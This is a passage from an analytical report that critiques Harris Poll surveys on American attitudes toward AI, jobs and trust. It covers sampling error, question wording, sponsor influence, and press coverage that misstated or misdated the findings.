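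The 41% may largely reflect employers that don't use AI rather than employers that neglect their workers. *AI Is Driving Workplace Gains but Deepening Job Anxiety for US Workers* (2026), a Harris survey for the staffing company Express Employment Professionals, found that 62% of employed job seekers said their company used AI. If the other 38% work for companies that don't use AI and so offer no help with it, a similar share of Milken's respondents would account for nearly all of the 41%. Job seekers are not typical workers, so the match may be partly luck, but the Milken figure would be more informative if it covered only people whose employers use AI.

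The widest gap in the Milken survey is between business leaders and other respondents. Kornbluh and Rodney (2026) report in *Milken-Harris Poll* that 68% of business leaders and 27% of workers expected to be better off in five years. With 502 leaders and 1,280 workers surveyed, the margin of error for the difference is about 6 points, so sampling error cannot explain the 41-point gap.

AI may not explain much of the gap either. The leaders are senior executives at large companies, who would probably be more confident about their future than the average worker even without AI. To isolate the effect of AI, Harris would need an earlier reading of the same gap, or a comparison between workers whose jobs are more and less exposed to AI. The 27% figure also does not mean that the other 73% expect to be worse off, because some may expect no change.

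A quarter of the leaders in Harris's Milken survey expected roughly half of current roles to be gone by 2031, and 56% expected entry-level roles to go first. Yet 90% of hiring managers told Harris that AI will never replace the need for employees at their company, according to Express Employment Professionals (2026). A manager could hold both views without contradiction, because a company that cuts half its roles still needs employees.

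One long-running Harris series on jobs is the Workforce Monitor, sponsored by the American Staffing Association, the trade group for staffing agencies. In the 2023 survey, 47% of employed Americans felt that automation could easily replace their jobs, according to AlbanyCEO's *Vast Majority of Americans Pessimistic on How AI Will Affect Employment* (2023). Fair Play Talks' *Hiring challenges to persist in 2026* repeats the figure and adds that it was 27% in 2017.

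A 20-point rise is much too large to be due to chance. But AlbanyCEO's account shows that the question was about automation, which may have made people think of factory robots and self-checkout machines in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2023. The number of people who feel replaceable probably did increase, but we can't tell from this question how much of the increase is due to AI.

### Use and trust

Harris's figures on how often people use AI come from the QuestDIY study of about August 2025. The Harris Poll reports that 8% used AI several times a day, 15% daily, 22% weekly, 9% monthly and 48% "a few times a month or less". These add up to 102%. Rounding could produce that total only if it raised the five figures by an average of 0.4 points each, close to the maximum of 0.5.

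The categories are also badly drawn. Someone who uses AI twice a month fits the last category, which ranks below "monthly" even though twice a month is more frequent. No category covers people who never use AI, so they are either counted in the 48% or left out of the question. The brief's 54% and the 48% in The Harris Poll's newsletter are therefore both unreliable as figures for monthly use. The most usable result is the 45% who used AI at least weekly.

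Even that may be high for the whole population. The top three categories include 23% who used AI every day. A year later, AP-NORC (2026) found that 11% of adults used chatbots daily and 15% used AI-powered search results daily. If no one did both, the total would be 26%, close to Harris's 23%, but many people surely do both. AP-NORC's repeated questions are better evidence of growth. Daily chatbot use rose from 6% in 2024 to 11%, and daily use of AI search results rose from 7% to 15%.

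Among QuestDIY respondents, 63% trusted AI less than their friends and family (39% much less and 24% somewhat less), 22% trusted it equally and 14% trusted it more. Friends and family are a demanding standard, and most people would probably trust their bank or newspaper less than them too. When asked about personal advice without a comparison, 40% distrusted AI, 31% trusted it and 29% were neutral. The 40% is the better measure of distrust, because someone can trust AI and still trust their friends and family more.

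Harris has measured AI use and trust repeatedly since ChatGPT's release, but in a survey that covers 14 countries. Page, an association of corporate communications executives, sponsors this yearly survey on confidence in business. In December 2025, 39% of respondents said they always or often used generative AI to look up a company or brand, up 10 points in a year, and 50% said they trusted the information it gave them, up 7 points (Page, 2026).

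The survey had 15,285 respondents, so changes of that size are not sampling noise, but they are weak evidence about Americans. If each country counts equally, the United States contributes one fourteenth of the average, and American use could have stayed the same while the average rose by 10 points. The Harris Poll (2026) also calls the 39% "GenAI usage", which is too broad a label for looking up a company.

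When Quinnipiac repeated its questions to Americans, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, but the share who thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21%. Americans seem to have adopted AI faster than they have come to trust it. This pattern fits QuestDIY's results, but a single survey could not have established it.

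### The direction of opinion since 2023

Harris has published few repeated questions on Americans' general view of AI since MITRE's series ended. Gallup and Quinnipiac have repeated such questions, and both found that opinion worsened between 2025 and 2026.

| Question | Pollster | Earlier readings | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025) | 39% |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
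| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years | Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March) |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 27% |

Quinnipiac's March survey had a margin of error of plus or minus 3.3 points. If the 2025 survey had the same margin, the margin for a change between the two is about 4.7 points, well below the increases of 11 and 14 points. The 11-point rise in expected harm came more from people who gave no opinion, whose share fell from 18% to 11%, than from those who expected more good than harm, whose share fell from 38% to 34%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that opinion had barely changed further by September.

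Answers to Pew Research Center's question on concern and excitement shifted by only 2 points between June 2025 and June 2026, so the souring does not appear on every measure. It seems strongest on questions about harm or jobs.

Gallup's longer series also shows why MITRE's last result can't be extended to the present. MITRE surveyed people in July 2023, when opinion was at a low point, and Gallup's figure for harm was also high that year. Attitudes then improved for two years before worsening again. Someone who had only MITRE's 39% and a pessimistic survey from 2026 would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that trust had fallen the whole time.

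The views of young people have changed the most. In July 2023, 57% of Gen Z and 62% of millennials told MITRE that they were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 30% of baby boomers. Gallup also found young people less negative than adults overall that year, with 30% of adults under 30 saying AI did more harm than good, 10 points below the figure for all adults. By 2026, the share among adults under 30 had risen to 47%, 8 points above the figure for all adults.

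Harris's 2026 survey would be weak evidence of this reversal by itself. It found that 42% of Gen Z expected AI to harm jobs and wages for people like them, compared with 39% of Gen X, 37% of baby boomers and 33% of millennials. If Gen Z makes up 18% of the sample and Gen X 25%, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 8 points, so a 3-point gap is too small to rely on. Only the 9-point gap between Gen Z and millennials is large enough to stand out, and barely so. But Quinnipiac found a wider gap between Gen Z and Gen X, with 81% and 67% respectively expecting AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. MITRE's description of young people as enthusiastic and older people as wary was accurate enough in 2023 but is now out of date.

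## How do sponsors and the press shape what the public hears?

Most Americans learn about Harris's results from news stories, and few read the full results. By the time a story appears, a sponsor has usually chosen the subject and a journalist has shortened the finding. Sponsors seem to have the most influence over which questions Harris asks, while the clearest errors occur when others retell the results.

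### What a sponsor can decide

A sponsor can choose the topic, help write the questions, pick which results to publish and set the date. In the Harris surveys, these choices often match the sponsor's own line of work. That alone doesn't suggest bad faith, since organizations naturally ask about subjects they know.

MITRE's surveys show how a sponsor's interests can affect the questions asked. In 2022, 70% of Americans agreed that industry should invest more in AI assurance "to protect the public". MITRE was developing assurance tools at the time and later said it was building an assurance lab "as a national resource". The survey statement mentioned a benefit of assurance but no drawbacks, and the term was probably new to most respondents, so many may have been endorsing only the idea of protecting the public. The result is reasonable evidence that people want someone to check AI systems,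 but weak evidence that they favor more spending on assurance over, say, stricter liability laws.

The choice of topic can matter as much as the wording. ETS, which makes tests such as the GRE, sponsored a survey in which 49% of workers felt underprepared for the next generation of jobs and 73% found it hard to know what level of AI literacy employers expect. A standard test is one possible solution to the second problem. Collibra sells software for tracking data and AI systems, and 90% of the technology managers in its survey supported federal rules requiring companies to disclose and document high-risk AI. Day reported both results in the same column.

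The Milken Institute released its 2026 poll at a favorable moment, the day Harris's leaders were joining discussions at the institute's Global Conference. It also used the announcement to promote its policy work, including research, due later that spring, on free community college programs. The poll had asked whether people supported government-funded community college training, an idea close to the subject of that research.

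Outsiders can rarely check which results a sponsor held back. Brookings' *From Hootie to Harry and Louise*, an essay on polling by interest groups, describes groups that publicize a poll to frame an issue and others that keep the findings private to plan their lobbying. MITRE's slides give answers from the 2021 wave about five risks, but readers can't tell whether Harris asked anything else.

In an undated guide for clients, The Harris Poll recommends "shiny penny" questions, which have a simple, surprising appeal, and suggests giving different outlets exclusive access to different data points. It also tells clients to choose question formats that "best serve the narrative". That advice is hard to reconcile with neutral measurement, because changing the format can change which side appears to have more support. The guide also recommends large samples, questions that clients can repeat over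 time, and an outside research firm for objectivity.

Media coverage is part of what Harris sells. Stagwell's *The Harris Poll* lists "earning organic media through public relations research" as one of the firm's three main lines of work. The Harris Poll's *Become The Voice Your Industry Trusts* tells potential clients that the firm's name "adds credibility to your data" and reports that one client's media mentions rose by 21,000%. Other pollsters offer similar services. Ipsos' *Research for Thought Leadership & Communications* offers to help clients use polls to meet public relations goals, and Gallup offers clients coverage in leading news outlets.

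Harris sponsored the QuestDIY study itself, and the brief is partly an advertisement for QuestDIY, the tool that produced its figures. Near the end, Harris recommends QuestDIY as a way to learn what consumers want, then invites readers to request a demo.

### Stagwell's AI business and the Axios partnership

Stagwell, which owns The Harris Poll, also sells AI products. Its *AI Products & Platforms* describes The Machine, which uses AI agents to run marketing work; Search+, which helps brands compete for attention in AI search; The Marketing Cloud, a set of self-service tools; and a platform for marketers that Stagwell is developing with the data company Palantir.

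Stagwell (2025) lists Harris's QuestBrand and QuestDIY among the "AI-powered products" it offers through The Marketing Cloud. In April 2026, Harris's brand-tracking software gained a voice-enabled AI analyst called Lou. Stagwell's *2025 Annual Report* puts the whole group's revenue at $2.9 billion, most of which presumably comes from ordinary marketing services.

It is hard to say which poll results would suit Stagwell best. Confidence in AI should help it sell AI tools, but worry about AI helps it sell research on how to win people's trust, and the QuestDIY brief makes that pitch. The company has also publicized results that an AI seller might prefer to avoid. In September 2026, it announced that 74% of voters in the Harvard poll favored a bipartisan agency to regulate AI, and that two-thirds put safe use ahead of competition with China.

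QuestDIY's study had the most direct commercial purpose, and its result was unusually positive. But Echelon's similar result suggests that Stagwell's interests aren't needed to explain it.

Much less is public about the terms of Axios's arrangement with Harris. Axios calls it a "partnership" and explains the ranking's method at length, but its method note doesn't cover whether either side pays the other, who writes the topical questions or who decides which answers to publish. Stagwell says it produces the reputation study "in partnership with Axios and The Harris Poll".

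Axios reports on a poll that carries its own name, and it relies on Harris, its partner, to interpret the results. In its 2026 story on the partisan split over AI companies, Axios quoted John Gerzema, Harris's chief executive, who linked the companies' rightward shift to their "innovation and market dominance". An outside pollster might have pointed out that the ranking shows how each party scores a company but can't show why the scores moved.

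Stagwell also uses the ranking to find customers. On the report's download page, it offers to take companies through the findings and explain what they mean for their brand. Some companies that Harris ranks may therefore also be its clients, and Axios's method note doesn't identify any. There is no evidence that clients receive better scores, and ratings from thousands of respondents are harder to influence than a question written for a single sponsor. A list of clients among the 100 companies would still help readers judge the ranking.

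### The case for sponsored polls

Harris and its partners generally name the sponsor, so readers can take its interests into account. MITRE also published its sample sizes, interview dates and question wording, though not the full topline results. It paid for two rounds of questions about AI before ChatGPT made the subject popular. Without a sponsor, Harris would have no figures from 2021 to compare with later ones.

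Some published results are embarrassing for business. In the Milken survey, 85% of business leaders felt pressure to appear further along with AI than they were. Gerzema told the conference that 81% thought most companies in their industry would be caught "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI, if anyone investigated, according to a transcript in the Milken Institute's *Abundance and Disruption*. The Next Big Think reported that between 82% and 88% of leaders personally supported each of several policies to protect workers, but only 21% to 45% said their companies were taking part in them. Executives have little reason to make up such answers, which are therefore probably more reliable than their optimism about the future.

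These results are less awkward for the Milken Institute itself, because evidence that companies are bluffing about their progress strengthens its call for coordinated national action. MITRE provided better evidence of independence by publishing a finding that weakened its own case. Its 2022 slides focused on public distrust of AI, but they also showed that concern about all five risks had fallen since 2021.

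### Does sponsorship change the answers?

Leeper and Thorson tested whether people answer online surveys differently when they can see who the sponsor is, comparing a university with a marketing firm. They looked for signs of careless answering, such as giving the same response all the way down a list, and found no evidence that the sponsor affected the quality of the answers. *Do Sponsor Logos Bias Online Surveys?* summarizes their study, and *Reproduction Files for 'Should We Worry About Sponsorship-Induced Bias'* contains their data.

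*The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error*, a study of web panel members, gives more reason for concern. It argues that the description of a survey can affect how people interpret the questions. For example, they might read a question differently if the sponsor is a coalition of gun owners rather than a coalition for victims of gun violence. Respondents who disliked the sponsor were more likely to give identical answers to every item in a grid. The two studies are compatible, since a university and a marketing firm have no obvious position on most subjects, while a gun owners' group has one on guns.

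This kind of bias is probably small in the MITRE surveys. The published questions don't mention MITRE, and they ran on an omnibus survey, so most respondents probably didn't know who was paying for them.

Neither study measures the effect of letting a sponsor help choose the questions, which matters more for Harris. YouGov's experiment on the human rights convention showed how much deliberately slanted wording can change a result, but nobody knows how often sponsors obtain such wording. To test this directly, researchers could have several sponsors with different interests each commission a question on the same subject, then randomly assign one version to each respondent in a single sample.

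### Two headlines that changed the question

In MITRE's July 2023 survey, 54% of adults were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its potential benefits. MITRE announced this accurately, and Axios gave the correct figure in its article, but under a headline saying that most adults "don't believe benefits of AI outweigh the risks".

The headline treats a feeling as a judgment. A patient can be more worried than excited about an operation and still believe that its benefits outweigh its risks. The 54% includes people who see AI this way, and the headline misrepresents their opinion. The technology site Fudzilla used the same figure under an even stronger headline, *Most Americans fear AI*, although its text also gave the original comparison.

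MITRE later simplified the result in a different way, stating on its web page that 46% of adults "are excited about the potential benefits of AI". That figure counts only adults who were more excited than concerned. Many of the other 54% may be excited too, so the share who feel some excitement is probably higher.

Describing a result of 54% as "most" is also risky, because the true share could be less than half if the error is as large as Pew found in opt-in samples.

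In the 2025 Axios Harris Poll 100, 77% preferred slow development that gets AI right to fast development with mistakes. Axios summarized this closely as "Take AI slow and do it right". AURN News, a radio news network, reported the same result under the headline *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), although the question wasn't about the current pace. Its text did quote the option respondents chose, so careful readers could notice the difference.

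The claim in the headline was probably true anyway. When AP-NORC asked about speed directly, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). That is close to Pew's 63% from February 2026. Both surveys took place after the AURN story, so they make the claim plausible for May 2025 but don't prove it. Readers who thought 77% of Americans held this view would still have overestimated the share by about 13 points.

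### A retelling by Harris's own strategist

Like journalists, people who run a survey can change its findings when they describe them. Libby Rodney, Harris's chief strategy officer, helped lead the 2026 Milken survey. Her newsletter reported in early May that 68% of workers were navigating the AI transition "largely on their own". Kornbluh and Rodney wrote in a Fortune opinion article on 20 May that 68% felt they were doing so "entirely alone", and the surrounding sentences were about Americans in general, not just workers.

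The survey's other results contradict "entirely". Only 41% of workers had received no AI support from their employer in the past year. Even if all of them were among the 68%, at least 27% of workers (68 minus 41) must have felt largely on their own despite receiving some support, or about two-fifths of the people the article describes as entirely alone.

The change from workers to Americans also matters because workers made up 64% of the adults in the sample. If 68% of those workers felt largely on their own, that is about 44% of all the adults (0.68 × 0.64), before any weighting. The result for workers therefore doesn't show that most Americans feel this way.

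The article also dropped the condition "with the right approach" from the finding that 69% of workers believed AI can create more opportunities than it eliminates. Both the announcement and The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Milken Institute–Harris Poll Listening Project* (2026) included those words, and Gerzema strengthened them on stage to "only with the right approach". The article went on to say that workers want leadership and a plan, which restores part of the meaning.

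Readers would reasonably expect a senior Harris executive to describe a Harris poll accurately, although an editor may have cut the missing words, and Fortune labeled the piece as commentary and disclosed Rodney's job. Allwork.Space republished the text, including the erroneous "entirely alone." In the trade press, MediaPost's *68% Of Workers Are Transitioning To AI 'On Their Own'* described the survey more accurately than Rodney's piece did, keeping both "workers" and "largely."

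Smaller details changed too. The share of Americans who wanted the government to start preparing workforce programs was 81% in Rodney's newsletter and 80% in Fortune. At the conference, Gerzema said the leaders' companies had at least $200 billion in revenue, but the figure in the announcement was $2 billion. He presumably misspoke, but a $200 billion minimum would have left only a handful of American companies to survey.

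### Old figures reported as new

On 25 August 2026, a local news site in New York's Finger Lakes region published *Harris Poll finds AI curiosity outpaces trust* (2026). It described "new findings" from Harris, but its figures match those in the undated QuestDIY brief.

Several of them also appear in the Harris newsletter *Curious but Cautious*, which attributes them to the "latest" QuestDIY study. Fifteen percentages in the newsletter are identical to those in the brief. A repeat of the survey would be very unlikely to produce that many matches. Even if opinion had not changed, two random samples of 1,000 people would match on a rounded percentage near 40% only about one time in five.

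The item on Social Security's anniversary gives a firmer date for the newsletter. The report behind that item came out on 14 August 2025, according to the Transamerica Center for Retirement Studies' *Social Security Is the Cornerstone of Retirement Income* (2025). The newsletter calls the report recent, so the newsletter almost certainly appeared that month or soon afterward.

The brief also mentions recent data showing that ChatGPT's brand was gaining strength among both Gen Z and baby boomers. The Harris Poll's *How Do Americans Think About The Skilled Trades?* describes the same pattern, and its figures for boomers cover the change from the first to the second quarter of 2025. The interviews behind the "new findings" were therefore probably about a year old when the local site reported them, even if Harris promoted the brief again in August 2026.

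The age of the figures matters because Gallup and Quinnipiac both found that opinion of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026. Readers of the local story would have taken a result from before much of that decline as current. The site did warn that Harris's summary included no sample size or interview dates. Harris could have prevented the mistake by dating the brief.
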